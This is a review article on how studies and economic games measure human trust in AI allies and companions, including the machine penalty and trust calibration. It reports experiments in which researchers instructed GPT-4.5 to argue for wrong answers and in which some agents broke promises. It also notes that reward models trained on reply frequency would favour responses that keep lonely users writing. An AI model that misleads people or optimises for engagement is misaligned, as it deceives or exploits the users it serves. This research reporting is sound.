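# Studying human trust in AI companions through games: ethics and the value of the data

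## What trust in an AI companion means and how a game can measure it

Researchers and companies study how people come to trust, doubt or abandon AI partners. These partners include AI allies, which play on the person's side in a game or joint task, and AI companions, which are chatbots or characters, such as Replika and Character.AI, with which people maintain a social relationship. The evidence comes from economic games played for money, cooperative video games, trials with companion chatbots and the records of companion apps. Collecting it raises ethical questions because researchers often hide something from participants and private conversations can become data. Developers also want to know whether they can use such data to decide what an AI system should aim at.

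### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Suppose an AI ally in a cooperative video game advises a player to leave cover and cross a bridge whose far side she cannot see. If the advice is good, her team takes the position, but if it is bad, she loses her character. Her trust is her willingness to be vulnerable to what the ally does while the outcome is uncertain. The ally's trustworthiness is how far it deserves that trust, for instance how often its advice is right. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (Haritz, Krone and Liebig, 2026) makes this distinction, treating trust as an attitude of the user and trustworthiness as a property of the system.

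Reliance is the player's act of crossing. Anyone watching the screen can see her cross, but not why she does it. She may trust the ally, be running out of time, or have planned to cross anyway.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, show that people can rely on an AI even when they have little trust in it. Undergraduates answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with "an advisor", which was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 instructed to argue for a set answer. For one group, the advisor argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations, and the students saw the correct answer after each one. In the exit survey, this group rated the advisor's reliability at 2.5 on a seven-point scale, yet 61% of them had adopted its answer in the fifth conversation.

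That figure needs careful reading because students had little confidence on the fifth question, and the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. Students whose advisor had always been right switched 95% of the time, so the bad record did reduce reliance, but not to the level the ratings would suggest.

A person's choice may also match the AI's advice because the two already agreed, so a match doesn't show that the person relied on the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on decisions with AI advice. To address this problem, 20 of them recorded the person's own answer before the advice appeared. In the bridge case, the game would have to ask the player for her plan before the ally gives its own.

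### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Researchers who study trust between people describe three grounds on which one person judges another: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence at the relevant task, benevolence is goodwill towards the person who trusts, and integrity is keeping one's word and following decent principles. Haritz and colleagues note that ability applies fairly well to AI, where it means functionality and reliability, but that benevolence and integrity fit software poorly because it is not an agent in the ordinary sense.

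Trust in an ally during a game task depends mainly on the ally's ability, because the game gives both partners the same goal. Someone who tells a companion about a failing marriage has no score to judge it by, and often there is no correct answer. She risks being steered badly or having someone else read what she wrote, so her judgement depends more on benevolence and integrity. Since the software has no goodwill of its own to assess, part of that judgement should concern the company that runs it. The emotional side of trust also matters more here. Haritz and colleagues distinguish cognitive trust, which rests on evidence of performance, from affective trust, which rests on feeling and perceived care.

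Researchers have adapted questionnaires to this awkward fit. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) examines the Human-Computer Trust Scale, which has nine items on competence, benevolence, perceived risk and "structural assurance", the belief that the technology has legal, contractual or physical safeguards. In practice, benevolence on this scale means that the design adequately supports users' own goals.

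Even in a simple task, people struggle to tell a failure of ability from a failure of integrity. Jones and colleagues asked the students whose advisor was always wrong whether it had made honest errors or had been instructed to mislead. The students rated the two explanations almost equally, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of seven, although only the second was true.

### Calibration as a gap

Trust is calibrated when it matches the AI's actual trustworthiness. Overtrust is too much trust for what the AI deserves, and undertrust is too little. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, turn this into arithmetic. They put human trust, H, and estimated machine trustworthiness, M, on a scale from 0 to 1 and take the signed difference:

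gap = H − M

A gap above a set tolerance, τ, counts as overtrust, a gap below −τ as undertrust, and anything between as calibrated trust. The tolerance was 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial tasks and 0.08 for hiring, on the reasoning that higher stakes call for a stricter test.

Ding and colleagues trace one participant who did legal tasks with a chatbot while a hidden observer planted flaws in its answers and later had it correct them. Four moments from that session show how the measure moves:

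| Moment | Human trust (H) | Machine trustworthiness (M) | Gap | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first exchange | 0.658 | 0.925 | −0.267 | Undertrust |
| After one planted flaw and a rise in the participant's trust | 0.876 | 0.730 | +0.146 | Overtrust |
| After a second planted flaw | 0.876 | 0.492 | +0.384 | Overtrust |
| After a correction and an explanation | 0.737 | 0.730 | +0.007 | Calibrated |

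The numbers used in the subtraction are unreliable. The opening value of M came from the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge that has little to do with whether the model can handle a particular legal file. As a result, all 15 participants in the study began in "undertrust" before they had typed anything, although they had described themselves as fairly willing to trust the chatbot. The large gap in the third row is partly due to timing, because M fell as soon as the observer planted the flaw, before the participant had seen it. Ding and colleagues warn that nobody has shown the two scales to be comparable.

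A small gap can also hide bad judgement. Suppose an ally gives correct advice seven times out of ten, and the player follows its advice seven times out of ten. Her reliance seems to match the ally's accuracy, but she may have followed all three pieces of bad advice and ignored three good ones. Raees and Papangelis therefore prefer to check case by case whether people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice.

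It is harder to say what M should count for a companion. Researchers can check an ally's advice against the result of the match, but they have no such check on whether a chatbot is a good confidant. Some critics also doubt that calibration is the right goal.

### The trust game

Economists have a standard way of making trust visible, which is to let people put money in another party's hands. In the version that Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) ran for *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, the participant starts with 100 points, which convert into a cash bonus. She sends any number of them, x, to an AI. The experimenter triples the amount, so the AI holds 3x. The AI then returns some amount, y, which can be anything from nothing to the whole 3x. The participant ends with

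(100 − x) + y

Suppose she sends 60 points and keeps 40, so the AI receives 180. If it returns half, she finishes with 130 points and is better off than if she had kept everything. If it returns nothing, she has 40. She breaks even when the AI returns exactly a third of what it received. The amount sent, x, measures trust because she risks those points on the AI's choice and cannot enforce a return.

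Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*, used a simpler form with a yes-or-no choice. Each player has 5 units of experimental money, and the first sends either 2 or nothing. If the first sends 2, the second receives 6 and can return any part of it. ChatGPT made decisions on behalf of another participant, who received the money. In Schimmelpfennig's game, by contrast, participants learned only that the AI would try to maximise its own points and that nobody knew how it reached its decisions. Someone who took that description literally would send nothing, since a partner trying only to maximise its own points has no reason to return any.

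Even between people, the number of points a player sends doesn't measure trust alone. Sending points is a gamble, so a bold person might send more than a cautious one who trusts just as much. The review *Trust Games and Beyond* describes one experiment that found no systematic link between attitudes to risk and decisions to trust, although those attitudes did explain choices when known odds replaced the human partner. It is unclear whether attitudes to risk affect how much players send to an AI, because some may treat it as another party and others as a slot machine.

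Generosity may also explain why people send money in a trust game. *The determinants of trust*, which draws on large representative samples in six OECD countries, found that the return people expected accounted for only a small part of the variation in how much they sent. Some people send money for reasons other than trust. They give to strangers without expecting anything back, or they like to see the total grow because the experimenter triples what they send.

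### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma both players choose at the same time, without knowing the other's choice. Each can cooperate or defect. Dvorak and colleagues used these payoffs:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 5 each | You 1, partner 8 |
| **You defect** | You 8, partner 1 | 3 each |

A player gets more by defecting, whatever the partner does. Defecting gives 8 instead of 5 if the partner cooperates, and 3 instead of 1 if the partner defects. But if both players defect, they get 3 each, when they could have had 5 each by cooperating.

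Cooperating involves some trust because it exposes a player to the worst outcome, the 1. Defecting can come from distrust or greed. One player may defect because she fears that her partner will, and another because he expects his partner to cooperate and wants the 8. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) cites earlier work on one-off games in which people expected an AI to cooperate as much as a human would, yet cooperated with it less and felt less guilt about exploiting it. To separate fear from greed, a researcher has to ask players what they expect as well as record what they do.

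Repeating the game also changes what cooperation means. Anwar and Georgalos had people play an AI over many rounds, with an 80% chance after each round that the game would continue. Mutual cooperation paid each player 30 points and mutual defection 17, while a lone defector got 37 and a lone cooperator nothing. If the partner cooperates until the player first defects and then defects for good, a player who always cooperates can expect 30 ÷ 0.2 = 150 points. A player who always defects gets 37 once and then 17 a round, for an expected total of 37 + 68 = 105. Even a purely selfish player would therefore cooperate with such a partner. High cooperation in a repeated game may reflect a sound calculation about the partner's strategy, without any belief that the partner means well.

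### What money adds, and what other measures miss

The main reason for paying participants according to their choices is that it makes them vulnerable to a loss, as the definition of trust requires. A participant can tell a researcher "I trust it completely" without risking anything, but may lose 100 points by sending them to an AI. Anwar and Georgalos paid £0.08 a point, so a player who cooperated with a partner who defected missed out on the £1.36 that mutual defection would have paid for that round. They paid for one randomly chosen game out of seven, and Dvorak and colleagues for one interaction out of 14. A player who does not know which decision will count has reason to take all of them seriously. The sums are still small, and risking a pound or two is very different from confiding in a chatbot every night for a year.

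Stated attitudes can differ from behaviour in paid tasks. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that people preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but that neither changed what they did when money was at stake.

Questionnaires remain useful because they can reveal the beliefs behind a choice. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted the AI, whether they thought its information was correct, and whether they would trust it more than other humans. These are three different beliefs, and only the second can be checked. Beltrão and colleagues argue that the top answer on their seven-step scale, complete trust, may be a sign of overtrust, and that a healthy result lies in the moderate-to-high range. Answers can also reflect a general liking for technology or agreement with whatever the AI said.

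App logs record what people did over months, in their own lives, without a researcher in the room. But the messages, session lengths and return visits in a log are not direct measures of trust. A user may open a companion app every evening out of habit, or in the first week out of curiosity about what it will say. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that people sent more messages to the most humanlike version of a chatbot than to the least humanlike one, but entrusted each with practically the same number of points.

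Lack of alternatives is perhaps the easiest of these motives to overlook. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) describes students who thought AI was poor at mathematics but used it anyway, one of them because there was nobody else to ask at two in the morning. A lonely user of a companion app may be in a similar position. A similar problem affects records of play, since a player who badly wants to win will follow an ally she doubts when she has no better plan.

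These confusions matter more when developers use the records to train an AI. An alignment target is what developers train an AI system to aim at or judge it against, such as users' stated preferences, their approval or their long-term benefit. A reward model is a separate model that developers train on human judgements or behaviour to score an AI's responses, so that they can select or reinforce the high-scoring ones. If developers train the reward model on how often people write back, it will give higher scores to responses that keep people writing, including the student at two in the morning.

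## Economic games with AI partners

In economic games, researchers can compare human and AI partners directly by keeping the rules and payoffs the same and changing only what players know about their partner. In many of these experiments, people cooperate less when they know their partner is a machine, a drop researchers call the machine penalty. However, some recent experiments have found no penalty, and in one of them people cooperated slightly more with an AI than with a person.

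### Early evidence of a penalty

In 2019 Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues published a study of bots in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Some players faced a person and others a bot, and the researchers told them, truthfully or falsely, which it was. The bots drew more cooperation than people did, but only when players believed the bots were human. Anwar and Georgalos cite the study as evidence that transparency about algorithms can reduce efficiency.

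Experience with a machine doesn't necessarily reduce the penalty. Liefooghe, Min and Aarts (2023), in *The effects of social presence on cooperative trust with algorithms*, describe an earlier repeated game in which the partner's supposed identity made no difference in the first round. A gap appeared in later rounds, even though the algorithm was adapting its play to encourage cooperation.

They found a similar pattern in their own experiment, in which 101 people played a trust game in two blocks of 64 rounds against the same program. Participants who believed they were playing the experimenter, whom they had just met on a video call, granted trust 43% of the time, compared with 23% for those who knew they faced an algorithm and had met nobody. Trust declined in both groups, but faster with the algorithm. In another group, participants knew they faced an algorithm but the experimenter stayed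 on the call. They granted trust 30% of the time, which was not reliably different from either other rate. The points had no cash value, so players risked no money by trusting, which makes the result weaker evidence than a paid game would give.

### When ChatGPT decides for someone else

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, tested whether the penalty extends to ChatGPT. Their experiment involved 3,552 people, of whom 2,905 played the games and 647 tried to tell human decisions from AI ones. In every interaction, one of the two players had ChatGPT's support. The researchers had collected ChatGPT's decisions in advance by giving it the same instructions as the participants. They then compared three arrangements:

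- **Transparent random.** A random draw handed the supported player's decision to ChatGPT half the time. The other player made two choices, one in case the decision came from a person and one in case it came from ChatGPT.
- **Transparent delegation.** The supported player chose whether to hand the decision over. The other player again made a choice for each case.
- **Opaque delegation.** The supported player could hand the decision over, but the other player made a single choice without knowing whether this had happened.

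Participants played the Trust Game and the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs already described, along with three other games. In the Ultimatum Game one player offers a split of 10 units and the other accepts or rejects it. In the Stag Hunt both players earn 8 if both cooperate, while a lone defector earns 5 and a lone cooperator 1. In the Coordination Game both players pick one of five planets and earn more if they pick the same one. The averages from the two transparent arrangements were lower toward ChatGPT in every game:

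| Decision | Toward ChatGPT | Toward a person |
|---|---|---|
| Trust Game: sends the money | 62% | 74% |
| Trust Game: units returned, out of 6 | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperates | 49% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt: cooperates | 70% | 76% |
| Coordination Game: picks the most popular planet | 60% | 69% |
| Ultimatum Game: units offered, out of 10 | 4.53 | 4.81 |

The Stag Hunt helps distinguish doubt about a partner from greed. A player who expects her partner to cooperate earns 8 by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so greed gives her no reason to defect. The fall from 76% to 70% therefore suggests that some players doubted ChatGPT would cooperate. Their doubt was mistaken, since ChatGPT cooperated every time in both the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Caution was more reasonable in the Trust Game, where ChatGPT often sent money but returned little. Players couldn't learn how ChatGPT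 behaved during the experiment because they received no feedback between decisions. They were reacting to the knowledge that an AI was deciding and to their existing beliefs about AI.

A real participant received ChatGPT's earnings, so a player who offered it less was taking money from a person and could not reason that a machine has no use for it. This design separates the effect of who makes the decision from the effect of who receives the money. Players were about as generous when the other person had chosen to delegate to ChatGPT as when the random draw had brought it in, so they were probably not punishing people for handing their decisions to a machine.

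However, the design may have enlarged the difference between how people treated humans and ChatGPT. In the transparent arrangements, the same person answered for both side by side, which draws attention to the contrast. Dvorak and colleagues also say they cannot identify the mechanism, although they consider a general lack of trust most likely.

The opaque arrangement, in which players did not know whether they were dealing with ChatGPT or a human, produced no loss. The researchers combined all the decisions into an index of their effect on payoffs, which was 0.65 toward ChatGPT, 0.69 toward a known human and 0.71 toward an unknown partner. Players thus treated an unknown partner as if it were a person, even though they expected others to delegate to ChatGPT. The supported players delegated in 41% of cases. If players had mixed their attitudes toward ChatGPT and toward a known human in that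 proportion, the index would have been about 0.67.

The effect of disclosure can therefore depend on how definite it is. Cooperation fell here when people were told that an AI was deciding, but not when they were told that it might be. People seem to have partly anticipated this, since they delegated slightly less often, 38% of the time, when the other player would know. Whether researchers may hide a partner's identity is a separate, ethical question.

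The 647 raters had trouble identifying ChatGPT from its choices alone, beating chance only in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where they were right 56% of the time. When they could also read the written reasons for each choice, they beat chance in every game except the Coordination Game, because ChatGPT's reasons tended to be more technical. To make ChatGPT more representative of the person it acted for, the researchers tailored its decisions using participants' answers to seven questions about themselves, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency, but players treated the tailored version no better.

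The model was an early version of ChatGPT, from January 2023. Nearly half of the participants had already used ChatGPT, and their experience did not significantly reduce the penalty, so familiarity alone doesn't seem to remove it. But the experiment cannot show how people would respond after seeing how an AI partner behaves.

### Taking advantage of a cooperative machine

In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) used a Trust Game to separate fear from greed, recording what people did after the AI had made the trusting move.

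The first player can end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second. The second player can then repay the trust, which gives each player 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. The second player already knows that the first has cooperated, so fear of betrayal cannot explain a selfish choice. The researchers recruited 600 people in Japan and compared them with 604 people from their earlier study in the United States. They set the AI to cooperate as often as human players did in the same role.

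| Choice | US, human partner | US, AI partner | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust Game: trusts the partner | 74% | 78% | 68% | 79% |
| Trust Game: repays the partner's trust | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperates | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

Americans were as willing to trust an AI as a person, but when it was their turn to repay, they repaid an AI less than half as often as a person. In Japan, the difference in repayment was small enough to be due to chance.

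The participants' feelings followed the same pattern. On a scale from 0 to 6, Americans who had exploited a cooperative partner reported guilt of 1.5 on average when the partner was human and 0.7 when it was an AI. Japanese participants who had exploited an AI reported 2.5, about the same as those who had exploited a person. Guilt may keep people in Japan from exploiting machines, but the researchers measured it after the choice and describe the link as a correlation.

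The study may have missed some exploitation in Japan because, by the researchers' own calculation, it had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it observed there. The evidence that Japan and the United States differ is stronger, but it comes from the Trust Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers also use "culture" to mean country of residence, and the two samples could differ in many other ways.

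The AI's points in this study went to nobody, so taking 100 points instead of 70 harmed no one. This may be why the American gap is so large. In Dvorak's experiment, where a person kept the money, people returned only about 8% less when ChatGPT had decided to trust them. The two experiments also differ in other ways, but Karpus and colleagues cite research in which people shared more with a computer when they knew its earnings would go to a human. However, the Japanese participants also knew of no human who would benefit, and more than half still gave up 30 points to repay the AI.

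### Fair agents and broken promises

If people take advantage of machines that always cooperate, a less accommodating machine might do better. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, tested this with 1,152 students in three Chinese cities. The students played ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma, changing partners every round and exchanging two messages before each choice. The AI agents ran on GPT-4, and the researchers instructed each one to be cooperative, selfish or fair, but never told it which move to make. Cooperative agents tried to help their partner, selfish agents considered only their own score, and fair agents balanced their own interest with the common one, leaning slightly toward their own.

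Half of the students knew whether their partners were humans or "intelligent machines". These students cooperated with fair agents about as much as with humans, clearly less with cooperative agents, and least with selfish agents. The machine penalty therefore disappeared for openly labelled AI only when the agents were fair.

This is more surprising because the students rated both the fair and the cooperative agents as more trustworthy, likable and fair than human partners, yet defected more often against the cooperative ones. As in the American Trust Game, believing that a machine would behave well did not stop people from taking advantage of it. In games with agents, perceived intelligence predicted a student's cooperation better than perceived trustworthiness did, and the best predictor was how much cooperation the student expected from other participants. Those expectations were highest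 among students who played fair agents. Students who played cooperative agents were split between expecting others to reciprocate the agents' cooperation and expecting them to exploit it.

Partners often promised in their messages to cooperate, but these promises were not binding. Cooperative agents always kept their word, fair agents occasionally broke it, and selfish agents often did. Wang and colleagues found that students cooperated most when their agents broke promises at a low rate, and less when the agents never broke them or broke them often.

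Wang and colleagues describe their findings as correlational. They assigned each agent one of three characters rather than a random rate of promise-breaking, and the curve combines all three, so we can't conclude from it that an AI can build trust by breaking a few promises. The agents that never broke a promise were largely cooperative, those that broke promises most often were largely selfish, and the fair agents lay between them, near the peak. Anything else that set the fair agents apart, such as what they wrote or how readily they responded to a partner's selfishness, could have produced the same curve. The students' behavior could also have caused the broken promises. According to the people who reviewed the agents' reasoning, fair agents broke agreements mainly to avoid risk or an unequal outcome, so an agent may have backed out because a student's messages led it to expect a defection.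 To test the effect of broken promises, a researcher would have to give every agent the same character and messages and vary only how often it broke its word.

A small penalty remained even with fair agents. Students reached agreements with them more often than with other humans, but also broke those agreements more often. These differences roughly offset each other, so overall cooperation rates were about equal.

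The other half of the students saw no labels and knew only that they were playing "intelligent machines or humans", but the main results stayed the same. This suggests that the cooperative agents' trouble came from their behavior as well as from being machines.

### Talking to the same partner over several rounds

In Wang's experiment, nobody met the same partner twice. Anwar and Georgalos kept each pair together for a whole game, which lasted five rounds on average, and varied when the players could talk. Their 234 participants, at two British universities, played seven of these games. Those with an AI partner knew it was a chatbot, which ran on GPT-5.2.

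| Partner and communication | Rounds in which the participant cooperated |
|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 49% |
| AI, one chat before the game | 84% |
| AI, chat before every round | 85% |
| Human, chat before every round | 76% |

A single conversation accounted for nearly all of the improvement, probably because GPT-5.2 gave people little to renegotiate. It opened with cooperation in at least nine games out of ten and rarely defected first. When cooperation broke down in the games without chat, the human had defected first in 99.6% of cases. About 40% of the participants in those games played in a way that matched a strategy of always defecting, and chat almost eliminated that pattern.

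People cooperated with the AI about eight percentage points more often than with the human partner, but the difference was at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.051) and shrank to three points in the last three games. The safer conclusion is that people cooperated at least as much with the AI, not that they preferred it.

The comparison has other complications. People had 120 seconds to chat with the AI but 40 with another person, because the model replied more slowly. The researchers also ran the games with AI chat in Lancaster and the other two conditions in Birmingham, though they don't expect the location to have affected the results. Finally, they had no condition in which two humans played without chat, so they could not measure whether there was a machine penalty without conversation, or show that conversation removed it.

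People also seemed to play differently with each kind of partner. The most common pattern was tit-for-tat (copying the partner's last move) with a human and unconditional cooperation with the AI. Both patterns look the same when nobody defects. In the games with AI chat, fewer than one round in six came after a defection and could help to tell them apart.

Anwar and Georgalos also report that participants almost always kept their promises to cooperate but carried out only about half of their threats to punish. This finding calls for caution because it combines statements by people and by the AI. People made a conditional promise ("I'll cooperate if you do") in fewer than one in twenty chats, so most of the promises counted were the AI's.

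### One AI among several people

The experiments so far paired a player with one partner. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, put three people in a group with one program and labelled the program either "human" or "AI". In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four. Each contributed token earned the group 1.5 tokens but returned only 0.375 to the player who gave it, so a player always earned more by keeping it.

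The label made no measurable difference among the 236 participants. Average contributions differed by 0.4 tokens between the two conditions, and a statistical test ruled out a difference of five tokens or more. The researchers chose the five-token threshold after registering their plan. Participants also cooperated at similar rates under both labels in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma afterwards.

This is good evidence about groups of this kind, but a weak test of how people treat an AI partner. Players saw only the group's total, so they could not tell who had contributed what. People also contributed much the same in groups where the program gave everything in every round as in groups where it gave nothing. If they did not respond to that difference, they were unlikely to respond to a label. Mutzner and colleagues accept much of this, and limit their conclusion to settings where individual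 contributions are hidden.

They also suggest that the human majority mattered. They summarise a 2025 experiment by Makovi and colleagues in which participants believed that all their partners were machines, and the penalty returned. Letting players punish one another raised cooperation, but the gap closed only when they could also reward one another.

### Making the AI seem more human

If people cooperate less with machines because they are machines, making the machines seem human might increase cooperation. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested this on 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States, all of whom knew they were talking to an AI. The most humanlike version had a name, such as Alex, and a human emoji. It wrote informally and warmly, varied its response speed and asked friendly follow-up questions. The least humanlike version had a robot emoji and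 kept to a neutral, factual tone.

People rated the first version as more humanlike, as intended, but not as more competent or intelligent. That may explain why the amounts they sent in the Trust Game didn't change, where the researchers could rule out all but a very small effect. People may make decisions about money based on what they think the AI can and will do, which a name and a friendly tone don't change.

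The overall average may hide differences between countries. Humanlike design raised the trust that Brazilians reported in a questionnaire, while Japanese participants reported less trust in a version that had the humanlike appearance but not the added warmth. Each version had only about 100 users per country, and the researchers treat these comparisons as exploratory. The study had no human partner, so it shows whether design changes trust in an AI but not whether people trust an AI less than a human.

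### Why the results differ

The partner's behaviour and the length of the game probably interact. Wang's cooperative agents and GPT-5.2 in the British experiment were both friendly partners that people could talk to, but the penalty appeared only with Wang's agents. Wang's students changed partners after every round, so defecting against an agent that always cooperated had no later consequences for them. The British participants stayed with the same AI, which usually defected after they did, so they had a selfish reason to keep cooperating.

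Repetition can also reduce trust, as it did in the experiment by Liefooghe and colleagues. Their program honoured trust at random, at a fixed rate, regardless of what the player had done. Longer play seems to support cooperation when the partner responds to how it is treated, and to reduce it when the partner doesn't.

Communication helps players agree on a plan, and its absence may explain part of the penalty that Dvorak and colleagues found. Their players had to guess what ChatGPT would do, and they guessed less consistently than with a person, even in the Coordination Game, where both sides wanted the same thing. Communication alone is not enough. Wang's selfish agents were fluent and reached many agreements, but they often broke them and drew the least cooperation of all.

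Players need feedback on how an AI behaved before experience can correct a prejudice about it. Dvorak's players never learned how ChatGPT had behaved, so they could rely only on their expectations. Mutzner's players received feedback, but it did not separate the AI's choices from the rest of the group's. A player with one partner and a clear record of its choices can judge it better, whether favorably or unfavorably.

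Culture matters too, but country alone doesn't explain the pattern. Students in China penalised cooperative agents but not fair ones. British participants penalised ChatGPT in single decisions without chat, while other British participants did not penalise GPT-5.2 after talking to it. The models also changed between these experiments, from an early ChatGPT to GPT-5.2, and the public's experience of them changed as well. No experiment has varied all of these conditions together, so their relative importance can only be inferred from a few studies.

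### What short games leave out

One limit of these studies is that participants had only small sums at stake, not their savings, health or marriage. Dvorak's participants earned roughly £2 for a task that took about 17 minutes. The American and Japanese players could win a bonus of about $2. The British students earned £14.89 on average, including a £5 fee for turning up.

The relationships are also very short. In the paid games, people dealt with an AI partner for one decision or for several rounds in a single session. GPT-5.2 started each game with no memory of the last one. A companion chatbot may draw on months of conversation, and its user has time to become attached to it, notice its mistakes and decide whether to forgive them. None of these games measured how trust recovers after a serious disappointment.

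A game also sets in advance what each side can gain, whereas users of AI companions have no defined payoffs and may not know what the company gains from their visits. The players' choices had no further consequences for the AI, and people may play differently when they know their choices will be used to train an AI.

Researchers assigned AI partners to people who had signed up for a paid or credited study, whereas people who download Replika choose to talk to a machine. The machine penalty may be much smaller or absent among these users. The comparison with a human partner also changes, because their alternative to the app may be a close friend or nobody, and is seldom an anonymous stranger.

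Leaving is also easier in a game, because a player who stops trusting her partner can keep her remaining points in the next round, whereas a user cannot take back what she has already told an AI companion.

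## Team games and video games with AI allies

In the economic games, a partner could gain by betraying the player's trust. An AI ally in a team game shares the player's goal, so the player mainly has to judge its ability, while busy playing.

To measure this judgement, some researchers asked players to rate their trust during or after the game. Others recorded only reliance, such as whether a team used the ally's answer. In two experiments in a commercial game, researchers asked players how much they liked each ally. These measures can give conflicting results, even within one experiment.

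### First impressions

Hand-and-brain chess splits every move between two partners. The "brain" names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the "hand" chooses a move with a piece of that type. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), Nargund, Caetano and colleagues had 21 players from a local chess club play a full game this way with an AI ally, choosing a role before each move. The ally, Maia, is a chess program that learned to predict human moves and therefore makes human-like mistakes. It played at a rating of 1500, the level of an intermediate club player, while the players' ratings ran from 400 to 2200. The players knew that their partner was an AI but not how strong it was.

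This mattered because most of them had said beforehand that they would take the brain role with a weaker or equal partner and the hand role with a stronger one, and now they had to guess how strong their partner was. In interviews after the game, several said they had begun by assuming the AI was competent. One low-rated player reasoned that it was probably rated higher than they were, and another trusted it for a while, assuming there was a plan behind its moves.

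A single mistake could end this early trust. One player said they changed their approach completely after a move that "lost me my knight", and from then on mostly tried to limit what the AI could get wrong. Another tested the AI by letting it name the piece to move when one of their own pieces was under attack, to see if it would notice. A third became more confident during the game because the AI's choices matched their own intentions, although agreement is a poor test of a partner who may be weaker than the player.

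Maia makes bad moves because it reproduces the errors that people make at its level. However, one player became convinced that it was playing worse on purpose, and another thought that it could play well but sometimes chose not to. The students with the misleading advisor, by contrast, couldn't tell that its errors were deliberate. In both cases, people had only the outputs to judge by.

The players gave these accounts after they knew the result, which may have affected their memory of the opening. Their choice of role is also an imperfect measure of trust, because both roles leave half of the move to the AI.

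### Deciding when to rely on an ally

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) recorded two kinds of reliance on AI in a quiz tournament. Teams could let an AI answer for them without seeing its answer first, or they could look at its suggestion and decide what to do with it. The 23 experienced quiz players formed nine teams and played 24 games. Before each round, a team picked two allies from a pool of AI agents that it knew only by nicknames such as "Magicarp". Entrants in an open competition had built these agents on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents' accuracy on the tournament's questions ranged from 30% to 80%.

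In the opening part of each cycle, any person or AI could interrupt the question to answer it. If the answer was wrong, the team lost five points and could not answer that question again. To prevent this, a team could mute an AI ally for the rest of the game. One team did so immediately after its ally interrupted a question to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence, when the correct answer was Christ.

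The researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams scored higher by muting their AI allies than they would have otherwise, and that they achieved 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. Teams muted a bad ally too late in 73% of cases, though usually not by much. In 18% of cases they muted a useful ally too early, by about ten questions out of 20.

A muted ally still made suggestions in the second part of the cycle, so a team could reject its judgement about when to speak but keep using its knowledge. A single trust rating would not separate trust in the ally's timing from trust in its knowledge.

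In this second part, each team first agreed on its own answer, then saw both allies' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams' own answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%. Always picking the better of the two AI answers would have scored 78%, so the human players improved on the AI answers.

Much of this reliance came from need. In about half of all cases, the team had no answer or little confidence in its own, and it then took an AI's answer 96% of the time. Those answers were right 73% of the time. Taking them was sensible, since a blank would have scored nothing, but it is weak evidence of how much the players trusted the AI.

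The cases in which the team had its own answer are more informative. Teams rarely gave up a correct answer for a wrong one (1.7%) and somewhat more often failed to adopt a correct one (3.9%). The second figure rose to 64.5% when one ally supported the team's wrong answer and the other had the right one. Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias. That may be too harsh, because a team has a fair reason to keep its answer when its allies are split. The confidence scores did not help settle such disagreements, since teams were right 52% of the time when they went by them.

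Teams got better at judging their AI allies as they played. When their two allies disagreed, teams picked the right one 27% of the time at first and 75% by the end. Their draft order also came to resemble the agents' actual performance, although they had no scores to start from. The question themes changed between games, so some of the improvement may reflect easier choices, but the players clearly learned something from watching their allies succeed and fail.

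### Blame when the result comes late

Quiz players learn within seconds who was wrong, but in a strategy game the result may come minutes after the decision that caused it, and more than one ally may have contributed to it. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, built a naval game to study this problem. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, the player divided five aircraft between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. One AI adviser recommended how many to use for defence, and another how many for attack. The researchers analysed six games from each of 26 players.

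The advisers did not recommend the best available strategies. Players did best when they sent their defenders late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser recommended sending them immediately and together. The attack adviser recommended attacking early, though the timing of the attack made less difference.

After a bad game, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late, even when they didn't change their defence. After a good game, they mostly kept the same timing. Players therefore moved away from the attack adviser's recommendation when the larger problem was their defence, which Parakh and Feigh interpret as blaming the wrong adviser.

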